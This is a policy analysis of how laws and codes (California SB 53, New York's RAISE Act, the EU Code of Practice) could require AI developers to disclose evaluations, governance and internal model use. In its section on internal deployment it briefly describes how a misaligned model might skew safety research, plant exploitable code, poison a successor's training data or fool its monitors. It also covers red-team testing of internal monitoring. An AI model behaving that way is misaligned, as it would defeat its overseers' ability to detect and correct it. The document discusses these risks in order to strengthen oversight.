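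Earlier models are a cheaper but still useful baseline, provided the developer names them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main comparison because no GPT-5.3 Thinking existed. But if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a series of reassuring comparisons can lead to a very dangerous model. McCaslin and colleagues call this a "ratcheting" effect.

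Human scores stop being useful when models far outperform the experts. STREAM then allows a developer to explain why it left them out and offer an alternative, such as a panel of biosecurity specialists who agree beforehand on which scores would concern them. This relies on judgment, but by people outside the company who commit to it before seeing the results.

Uplift studies test people instead of models. Participants attempt a task with and without AI help, and the researchers measure the difference. These studies come closer to the real threat than a quiz does, but they are often small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 OpenAI study with 100 participants, which found at most a mild effect, and a 2025 Anthropic laboratory trial with eight. The entry for the Anthropic trial gives the finding as "no evidence of uplift"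 and includes no statistics. A later study with 57 novices found that AI help made their answers about four times as accurate.

A trial with eight people is too small to rule out a large effect. Suppose four people worked with the model and four without, and that three of the first group succeeded but only one of the second. The success rate would have tripled, but by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, a gap at least that large would appear about half the time even if the model made no difference. A developer could truthfully report "no significant uplift", and without the sample size, readers couldn't tell how weak that evidence was.

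STREAM's first version does not fully cover uplift studies, though an appendix offers preliminary advice and recommends borrowing from the reporting rules for clinical trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers them directly, but avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Official guidance is also scattered. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find weaknesses, and refers readers elsewhere for more on agents. A legislature that simply adopted STREAM would therefore have a good rule for biology quizzes but an incomplete one for many other evaluations, although most of STREAM's questions would still apply to them.

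### From a score to a decision

Developers usually run many tests before reaching one conclusion about risk, so readers need to know which tests that conclusion was based on. STREAM requires the developer to explain how much each piece of evidence counted and what results would have led to a different conclusion. If a company can't describe any result that would have changed its conclusion, its tests probably played little part in the decision.

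The checklist also covers how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed. The number of days is easy to state and much harder to misreport than disagreement. In the checklist's hypothetical example, three of eight team members object to the risk rating, and the company explains how it dealt with each objection. Many companies seem unlikely to publish that. A duty to report disagreement might also discourage staff from putting objections in writing, so this item may work better in a confidential report.

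### How three system cards scored

Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write the STREAM standard, applied it to the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them graded independently, and then the group settled disagreements. They sent their results to the companies for comment.

| Model report | Criteria at least partly met, for its best-reported test |
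|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to every test. A multiple-choice quiz, for instance, needs no account of its graders.

Together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full, more than any one of them met alone. For the virology test, Gemini's report gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Each company could have improved its report by copying a competitor, and some of the missing facts, such as the number of questions, were already in the papers that introduced the tests. The omissions look more like inconsistency than deliberate secrecy. This is good evidence for a common list of required disclosures.

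No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the specific results that would have overturned its conclusion. The Opus 4 report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions required planning or only recall. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how a combination of results would have changed the overall rating.

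These figures cover three unusually detailed reports on models that are now several generations old. They can't show how a current system card would score, and the graders thought reporting was becoming more detailed.

### What the EU Code adds

California regulates only the summary. The EU Code also sets standards for the tests and requires far more detail in the Model Report to the AI Office.

| What a reader needs | SB 53 transparency report | EU Model Report |
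|---|---|---|
| The threat | No specific item | Results of the company's risk modelling |
| The threshold | No specific item; the framework describes the approach | Why the risk is acceptable, including the safety margin |
| Version and safeguards | No specific item | Versions on the market; scores across versions |
| Elicitation | No specific item | How the testers elicited the model's abilities |
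| Sample size and uncertainty | No specific item | No specific item |
| Baseline | No specific item | Human scores, where applicable |
| Examples | No specific item | At least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant test |
| Outside evaluators | The extent of their involvement | Their available reports; their access and resources; why the company chose them, or why it had none |
| Conclusion | A summary of results | A detailed justification, and the conditions under which it would fail |

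Requiring five random evaluation examples is a good idea that other legislatures could copy, because a company that picks its own examples can choose flattering ones. The AI Office can ask for more if five are too few.

The European list has no explicit item for sample size or uncertainty, although the Code requires tests to have "internal validity" and mentions adequate samples and statistical significance as ways to show it. The list also doesn't require a company to disclose when it set a threshold. Signatories must confirm their frameworks at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, but much of the testing may be over by then. A drafter could adopt the list and add one sentence to fill each gap.

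**Access, time and resources.** Under Appendix 3 of the European Commission's Code of Practice, internal and outside test teams must get adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, that includes its internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Teams must also get relevant information, such as earlier test results, and enough computing power, staff and engineering support to repeat tests and fix faults that would lower the model's score. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. The company must describe the access and resources in its Model Report, so the AI Office can see how much time and effort went into a reassuring result.

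Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators for each systemic risk, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. The search could be, for instance, a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators count as independent if they do not depend on the company financially, operationally or for management.

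SB 53's phrase about the "extent" of outside involvement is much weaker. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how outside assessors can confirm a company's claims, add independence to the methods, or supply missing expertise. A developer could write "two third parties contributed to our assessment" whether those parties had repeated its most important test or commented on a draft. STREAM doesn't solve this problem, because none of its 28 criteria requires the developer to disclose who ran the test.

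A better rule would require developers to disclose who evaluated the model, what the evaluator tested, which version it had and for how long, who paid, and whether it was free to publish its findings. Contracts can prevent this disclosure. Even the European duty to pass on outside evaluators' reports does not override existing confidentiality obligations, so the rule should require developers to sign contracts that let the regulator see the full report.

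### Cost and danger

Most of the facts in the fuller version of the 62-point result take almost no work to report, since anyone who ran the test already has them. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for every criterion and found that many took only a few sentences.

Better evidence costs more, but the expense can be small for a company with over $500 million in revenue. In one sample, 15 experts get $200 an hour for a test of up to eight hours, which comes to at most $24,000 before bonuses. Time is scarcer than money because developers test under pressure to release, and a long disclosure form could take the safety team away from testing.

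A sensible compromise is to require full detail only for the tests that support the developer's conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute reports that INESIA, France's evaluation institute, recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which results matter for the decision. STREAM similarly lets a developer omit the threshold for a test if it discloses that the test contributes little to its safety assessment. This approach would also require developers to state which tests they relied on, which is useful to know in itself.

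Some details could help an attacker, and publishing test questions can spoil a test if the questions end up in a later model's training data. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends selective disclosure for this reason. STREAM lets developers redact the dangerous parts of an example, or show sensitive details to an independent body that then publicly vouches for them. How much to redact is a separate choice, but these risks apply only to the questions, the model's best answers, and the methods for getting past its safeguards. The number of questions, the confidence interval and the date of the threshold would not help someone make a weapon.

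## What to require about governance

Even a well-reported test reduces risk only if someone who can delay a release acts on the result. Governance information covers who that person is, how they decide and who can overrule them. California addresses this indirectly, by including the review of assessments before a release and "internal governance practices" among the ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover. But the statute, in AGORA's copy, doesn't require developers to name a role, a reporting line or a conflict of interest.

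### Facts and intentions

Anyone drafting a rule or grading a framework can test each sentence by asking what evidence would show it to be false. "The chief risk officer must sign before any release" is checkable because a single release without the signature would disprove it, whereas "We are committed to rigorous oversight" only states an intention that no record or witness could disprove.

Outsiders most need answers to six questions:

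- Who may approve a release?
- Who can stop one that the chief executive wants?
- To whom do the people who assess the risks report?
- Do any of the people who assess or approve a model gain from its release, through bonuses or responsibility for the product?
- Where can staff take a concern, and can they go around the person it is about?
- Who outside the company reviews these arrangements, and what may they look at?

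*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examines twelve companies' written commitments, some of which are quite specific. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but company leaders can decide without it, and the board can reverse their decision. This is a good disclosure because readers can see who holds the power, even if what it shows about the group's influence is not very reassuring. Google DeepMind named three internal councils in one version of its framework and replaced them with an "appropriate governance function" in the next, so readers could no longer tell which body would review a decision.

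Companies are organised differently, so a law requiring every developer to appoint a risk officer might create a job title with no power. A disclosure duty avoids this problem if developers must answer every question but may answer "nobody". A developer might change its arrangements rather than publish "nobody can stop a release that the chief executive wants", and if it did publish that, the regulator would at least know about the problem.

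People with formal power may never use it, so a rule could also require developers to report each year how often the person with a veto refused a release, delayed it or attached conditions. The report could also include how many concerns staff raised and how many led to a change. These numbers are easy to misread, since an empty complaints channel could mean that staff are content or that they are afraid. Still, a company that has released twenty models without once attaching a condition should expect to be asked why.

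### The ten California topics

The table groups the ten topics by purpose and keeps the statute's numbering. The right-hand column describes what a checkable answer would contain, which is more than SB 53 requires.

| Purpose | Topic in SB 53 | A checkable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judging risk | 2. Capability thresholds | Each threshold, its test and the result that counts as crossing it; how often the company tests; who declares a threshold crossed |
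| | 5. Use of third parties | What outsiders assess; who chooses and pays them; their access; whether the company can edit or block their findings |
| Reducing risk | 3. Mitigations | The safeguards required at each threshold; the test each must pass; what happens if one fails |
| | 7. Security of unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model | The kinds of attacker the company aims to stop; the security standard it meets; the date of the last outside test and who ran it |
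| | 8. Critical safety incidents | Who decides that an event qualifies, and how fast; who may shut a model down; the date of the last rehearsal |
| Deciding | 4. Review before release or extensive internal use | Who reviews which documents; the rule for saying no; what counts as "extensive" |
| | 9. Internal governance | The role responsible for each process; its reporting line; who checks that staff followed the framework, and how often |
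| | 10. Risk from internal use | Who approves internal use; how the company would notice a model getting around its controls |
| Keeping the framework sound | 1. Standards and best practices | The name and edition of each standard; the parts the company follows; any departures, with reasons |
| | 6. Updates | The events that trigger a review; who approves a change; the criteria for a "substantially modified" model |

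Some companies have already published specific answers on several topics. Amazon named the encryption standards that protect its models, while xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Naver, a South Korean company, committed to evaluating its models every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company can tie safeguards to a threshold. In the August version, a model crosses the cyberattack threshold if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that would stop most attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that these safeguards may not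 be sufficient, but readers can see what they are and argue for stronger ones.

Answers about third-party review should be especially clear about its scope. Anthropic committed to an outside review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that a meeting took place without asking whether the decision was sensible. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

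Many developers may have little to disclose on the tenth topic. Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly described research plans for keeping control of their models, and few described safeguards they could put in place. A developer that has no tested safeguard yet could still give a checkable answer by saying so and setting a date by which it will report again.

### What New York adds

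New York requires a framework that covers the same ten topics. But the amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, while a California developer need only describe how it "approaches" them. Like "carries out" in the FRONTIER Act, "handles" refers to what the company actually does.

The act does not define "in detail", so a court may have to, as with California's wording. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for each later one, when a large developer fails to publish a "compliant document". The new office in the Department of Financial Services could define "in detail" sooner through its rulemaking power, which also lets it add publication requirements. An obvious use of that power would be to require developers to answer questions like the six above.

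A large developer must file the disclosure statement separately with that office, and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current one. The office can fine the developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the information changes materially or the model's ownership changes.

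A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more, so the state will learn very little about a listed company's shareholders. The act refers to ownership but not votes, so a founder who controls a listed company through shares with extra voting rights might not appear.

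Ownership information shows who might be able to put pressure on management, but not who approves a release. The three contact persons on the form don't need any authority over models either, because their job is to receive official inquiries. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact details. The text doesn't make clear whether the ownership information will be public.

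Large developers also share the cost of running the office. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California has no such charge and that New York's legislators removed the original bill's requirement that large developers hire third-party auditors.

### Responsibility, resources and culture in the EU Code

The EU Code goes beyond disclosure and sets out how a company should divide responsibility for risk. Under the European Commission's text, a signatory is presumed to have defined responsibilities clearly if it makes these four assignments:

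- A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees risk management.
- The executives who run activities such as research and product development manage the risks that those activities create.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, and must not also run research or products.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the arrangements are adequate.

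A company may divide the work differently if that suits its structure. The rule for the monitoring executive addresses conflicts of interest, which the California and New York framework topics do not mention. A disclosure law could require a company to say whether the executive who monitors risk also runs research or products.

Signatories to the Code must describe in their frameworks how responsibility is divided. In each Model Report, they must explain how they decided to proceed, including whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision. They must also keep track of key decisions so that they can show the AI Office how they followed the Code. They must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, and each time identify any breaches of the frameworks and explain why they happened. Information about these breaches would be some of the most useful governance information a regulator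 could get, but neither California nor New York requires developers to report it.

The Code is less precise about resources. It requires boards to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power, in amounts "appropriate" to the risk. A checkable disclosure would give the number of people who work mainly on assessing and reducing severe risk, their share of the company's computing power, and how often the company turned down their requests for more. The rule would have to define who counts as safety staff, or a company could inflate the number by including engineers who do other work, such as filtering spam.

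The Code's examples of a good risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff are comfortable raising concerns and internal reporting channels that people use. It also mentions yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy, although legal protection for whistleblowers is a separate matter. Survey results are easy to publish, but readers need the exact question and the response rate. If 90% of respondents feel safe speaking up but only a fifth of the staff responded, the worried employees may not have answered.

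### How published frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, two others reviewed every score, and the team published its reasoning for all 780.

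Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%.

The median governance score was only 20%, but a company that matched the best score on every governance criterion would reach 75%, compared with 39% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices already exist but most companies have not adopted them, whereas methods for analysing AI risk may still need to be invented. If they are right, a law can reasonably demand more on governance now.

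Companies had generally written more about how they make decisions than about who checks those decisions. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on their rules for whether to proceed with a model. Eight scored zero on having an executive risk officer, and seven on internal audit.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, covers more than frameworks. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it into 37 indicators across six domains, from current harms to whistleblowing. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

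| Company | Stelling and colleagues, total | Stelling and colleagues, governance | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | D |

OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the index's own table but a C+ in its text.

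The index found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these sometimes lacked "quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". For instance, it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. The reviewers found no defined decision-making authority at xAI.

In both studies, the graders chose the weights. Stelling and colleagues weighted their four groups of criteria equally, so governance made up 25% of the total. If it had made up less than about 19%, with the other three groups sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would have ranked above Anthropic. The low scores are more robust than the ranking. No company scored above 49% in any group, so reweighting the four groups could not raise any company's total above 49%.

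The institute let each expert decide how much each indicator mattered and kept the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. Three of the four indicators in the "Governance & Accountability" domain concern whistleblowing, so readers can learn little from Anthropic's B there about who approves its releases. The institute also assesses companies on whether they completed its own survey.

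The two studies are less independent than they look, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in SaferAI's ranking.

Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. For example, they note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card even though it had committed to share evaluation results. They scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, not the separate Frontier Compliance Framework that the company published in December, just before SB 53 took effect. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026. A low score in either study is not evidence that a company has broken the law, because the graders used their own standards, which go well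 beyond SB 53.

### One sentence made checkable

Suppose a framework contains the sentence "Leadership reviews the risk assessment before each release." Any manager might count as leadership, the review might last five minutes, and the reviewers could approve the model whatever they read. An invented developer could replace it with this:

> The chief executive and the chief risk officer must both approve each release in writing. The chief risk officer reports to the board's risk committee, does not manage research or products, and receives no bonus tied to sales or release dates. At least five working days before deciding, both officers receive the full test results, any outside evaluator's report and any written objections from staff. They may not approve a model that has crossed a threshold in this framework unless every safeguard required at that threshold has passed its test. If they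 disagree, only the board's risk committee can authorise the release. We keep the signed decision, the evidence and any objections for five years.

The new version names the roles, the evidence, the decision rule and the record. The transparency report for a particular model could then state what happened:

> Both officers received the evidence on 24 February and approved the release on 3 March. The model had crossed one threshold, and all four required safeguards had passed their tests. One staff member objected in writing.

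An official could ask for the signed decision and compare the dates. If one of the safeguards had failed its test, the company's own file would show that it had broken its framework. The official still couldn't tell whether the thresholds were sensible, or whether the chief risk officer would defy the chief executive.

A statute can require the developer to disclose, for each decision to release a model, which role decides, what evidence that person must see, what rule they apply and what record the company keeps. Few companies would disclose all of this voluntarily, because each detail is a promise they could break.

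## What to require about models used inside the company

A rule that applies only to releases doesn't cover a model that stays inside the company. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party. If a developer starts using a model for its own research in February and releases it in August, the public gets the report after six months of use. If the developer never releases the model, it never has to publish a report. According to AGORA's copy of the act, giving an outside firm access mainly to develop or test the model doesn't count as deployment either.

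This gap has become more serious as developers use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic rates its research and engineering tasks on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026, 26% of tasks were at the second-highest level, where the company's model Claude does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). In February the share was under 1%, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform (International Business Times, *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor*, 2026).

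A model with that much access can do harm without reaching a customer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that a misaligned or compromised model could skew safety research, leave exploitable weaknesses in code or poison its successor's training data. Spies could steal the model, and insiders could misuse it without anyone outside the company knowing it existed. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so it didn't depend on a product release.

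### What the law asks

The framework that SB 53 requires describes only a developer's general approach to internal use. The state gets up-to-date information through a separate duty. Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its own frontier models. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing.

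The office must restrict these confidential summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law, to staff with a specific need to know. From 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymized information about safety incidents, but the act doesn't require that report to cover internal-use summaries.

The word "any" allows evasion, because a developer that did no assessment in a quarter could argue that it had nothing to summarize. A developer that did one might satisfy the requirement by writing, "We assessed catastrophic risk from internal use and judged it to be low," and the office would learn almost nothing from that.

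New York and Illinois also require confidential quarterly summaries. The EU Code requires signatories to describe in the Model Report how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The California summary, by contrast, covers only assessments of risk. But the Model Report is due before a model goes on the European market, so a company may not have to write one for a model it never sells. Signatories must also report serious incidents throughout a model's life, but these reports help only after something has gone wrong.

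Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the California act nor the EU Code specifies which facts about internal use a developer must report. New York and Illinois don't specify them either.

### A list of facts to require

Charnock and three co-authors at MATS Research drew up questions about internally deployed models, which they define as models that a developer uses for "privileged tasks". These are tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure, such as AI research, generating training data, testing models and maintaining the systems that train and run them.

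Earlier papers limited the term to models available only to the company that built them. The newer definition is better for a disclosure rule because it also covers a public model that the company uses on its own training code. Under the older definition, a developer could escape the duty by releasing the model, even if it kept using the model internally in the same way. California's phrase "internal use of its frontier models" also avoids this problem, so drafters can copy it.

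The table gives the most useful questions from the proposal's four categories, with the main risks that its authors see in answering them.

| Category | Questions | Risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones, for instance in cyberattacks? What share of the computing power for running models inside the company do they use? | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up |
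| Usage | Which tasks do the models perform? Do they run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how? | Rivals learn the company's methods; heavy reliance on AI may attract criticism |
| Safety mitigations | What monitoring and controls apply? Has the company tested whether a model can consistently fool its monitors? | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn how to get around the safeguards |
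| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? Who has access? What will it do if a model behaves in a worrying way? | The company may avoid looking for problems that it would have to report |

The question about fooling the monitors is especially good, because a company could list a dozen safeguards that nobody has tried to break. David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

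For most of these risks, the paper recommends a high-level public summary and a fuller confidential report to a regulator or trusted evaluator. For example, a company could tell the public that its models write code and generate training data, and tell the regulator which training systems the models work on and how autonomously. It could publish its methods for training a model to behave well, since these seldom reveal a specific weakness, but keep the design of its monitors confidential. For now, the paper recommends letting companies decide where most items belong. A legislature should be more specific, because otherwise companies will put anything embarrassing in the confidential report.

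The authors accept that answering every question has costs, and would give priority to four disclosures:

- the worrying behaviours that the company monitors, and its planned responses
- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
- the safeguards on internal models
- the share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews, and how

Companies already publish, or have promised to publish, something close to the first three. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. The fourth will probably meet more resistance because a low number would look bad, but it is also the hardest to answer vaguely. Drafters should also ask how long models run without human steering, which the shortlist leaves out. A developer could answer in a sentence, and a shift from minutes to days would be an important warning.

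One proposal is for a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly, rather than a section in a system card. A card might cover how internal models helped build the released model, but it could easily miss other research going on at the same time.

### Reporting how AI builds AI

In October 2026, ARI proposed a narrower duty that would require major developers to disclose whether, and how extensively, they use their own AI to develop new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). The disclosures are meant to give federal officials a clearer view of how AI is used to build new AI, a cycle that may be speeding up. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship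 with developers at the time.

In its August blueprint, ARI had proposed a version of this duty modelled on the reports that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Each developer would file every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it had automated its research. The reports would rely mainly on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' time the AI replaced, would only supplement those figures.

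Developers would also report whether their human oversight meets a fixed test. One condition is that people can and do intervene before an AI system's output enters the wider research. Another is that the output arrives slowly enough for a supervisor to properly assess each action. Anthropic would probably not meet the second condition. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. An automatic monitor blocked about 0.002% of their actions, or more than 20,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority.

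Under ARI's blueprint, a developer could admit all this safely because no truthful disclosure would by itself lead to a penalty. The filings would be confidential, and public summaries would cover only safety, evaluation and oversight. The government would publish combined figures for the industry.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), relies more on companies' goodwill. Companies would voluntarily share information about automation trends, while Congress would legislate for transparency about risk management, incidents and a few other matters. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes among those matters the documents that describe the values a company wants its models to follow, which Charnock and colleagues' list omits. ARI's approach to the automation figures seems better, because the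 companies with the most alarming figures have the least reason to volunteer them.

Some companies disclose a good deal voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers AI-led research, oversight of agents and the use of computing power. To measure AI-led research, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. Another company could use the same scale and get a different number for similar work, so a law meant to produce comparable figures would have to specify the method.

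Computing power is easier to count but can also mislead. Anthropic warns that safety research usually needs less of it than training a frontier model does, so a small share for safety research doesn't necessarily mean a company neglects safety.

Outside reviewers have also published some information. In May 2026 METR released a risk report for which four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) had let it use the strongest models they had in-house. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used a private version of the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An official with only a short summary of Anthropic's assessment would have had little chance of spotting this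 possibility.

### Secrecy, racing and burden

Commercial secrecy is a good reason to keep some of these facts from the public but a weak reason to keep them from a regulator. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see extensive private evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions on risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. Any public summary of internal use should include at least these two things.

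A company might speed up if it learned that a rival had moved much of its computing power to AI-run research. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend keeping detailed figures on computing power confidential where publishing them could fuel a race. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, sees a similar danger in announcing training dates, because competitors could change their plans to try to beat those dates.

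Openness might also help companies slow down. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a game-theory analysis by researchers at MIT and Columbia in which trust and transparency allow rival AI firms to slow down. Presumably a company can hold back more easily if it sees others doing the same. Confidential filings reduce the risk of a race, but they also keep rivals from seeing this. There is little evidence for either effect, so the safest course for now is to require the detailed figures in confidence and publish industry totals, as ARI suggests.

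The burden is harder to judge because Charnock and colleagues didn't estimate it. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models, and they expect later reports to reuse existing test results. Belfield similarly argues that companies already have most of the information he wants them to share before training, such as expected computing power and testing plans. Companies are less likely to have information on research automation already, and may have to build a new system to measure it before they can report it.

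Requiring a filing after every material change could become a nuisance if the threshold for "material" is low. Anthropic's figure for AI-led work rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, an average of more than four points a month, so the company could be filing constantly. Charnock and colleagues cite a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy to make a report's length depend on how much capability or risk has grown since the last one. After a quarter with little growth in either, a developer could mostly reaffirm its previous safety argument. Charnock and colleagues would still require it to report every new privileged use, even one it thinks the old argument covers.

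## Whether evaluations and governance must appear in one document

Neither the three state laws nor the EU Code of Practice requires a developer to put evaluation results and governance information in one document. All of them rely on two documents, the framework and the report on each model. These overlap because the report must include some information on how the developer applied its framework to that model.

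### What the texts require

AGORA's copy of SB 53 covers the framework and the transparency report in separate subdivisions, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as two of the act's four major obligations. The two connect in one item of the report, where a large developer must summarize "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements of the frontier AI framework" for the model in question. For example, if the framework requires the chief risk officer to approve every release, the report should include that approval among the steps.

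Governance therefore belongs in both documents, as a plan in the framework and as a record in the report. But a developer could fill the summary with technical safeguards and leave out who approved the release. The attorney general would then have to argue that the summary was incomplete without the approval.

The act also lets a developer comply by publishing the report's contents "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card". In the alert *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine takes this to mean that developers whose cards already contain the information have met the duty.

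The clause covers only the transparency report. The act doesn't prohibit a developer from including its framework in the same document, but it doesn't expressly allow this either. The developer must publish the framework "clearly and conspicuously", and it would struggle to argue that a framework placed deep inside a system card meets that requirement.

It is less clear whether the framework itself has to be a single document. The law firm ZwillGen advises that large developers will have to compile their policies under a "new unified frontier AI framework", but "unified" is the firm's word. The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", which could describe a set of documents. But Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the penalty is for failing to publish "a compliant document". A company with its protocols spread over several policies would struggle to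 show which one complied, so ZwillGen's advice is prudent even if the act doesn't strictly require a single document.

A developer might also want to split the transparency report, putting the basic facts from paragraph (1), such as the release date and supported languages, on a product page and the risk summaries from paragraph (2) in a system card. It is unclear whether the law allows this. Paragraph (2) requires large developers to include the summaries "in the transparency report required by paragraph (1)", which suggests a single report. But the larger-document clause covers the information in "paragraph (1) or (2)" and deems the developer compliant with "the applicable paragraph", which suggests that each can be satisfied separately.

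The drafters may have chosen that wording simply because smaller frontier developers have to satisfy only paragraph (1). The text still slightly favours permitting the split, since the clause also applies to large developers and treats the paragraphs one at a time. This reading is not settled law, but a developer can avoid the question by copying seven short facts into its system card. The clause gives less support to a developer that spreads the risk summaries over four documents, because it refers to "a larger document" in the singular.

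California's legislators considered linking the two documents more closely. A 2025 State Assembly committee analysis describes amendments that would have required developers to include capability thresholds in both their safety protocols and their transparency reports, and to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold. The enacted law requires thresholds only in the framework, so a report can omit them.

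New York's amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's larger-document clause almost word for word, so the same reading applies. The number of documents matters more here because of the penalties, and the act doesn't specify how to count violations. A developer with a defective framework and a separate defective report might face the maximum penalties for a first and a second violation, $4 million in total. A developer that had combined them could argue that it had published only one defective document.

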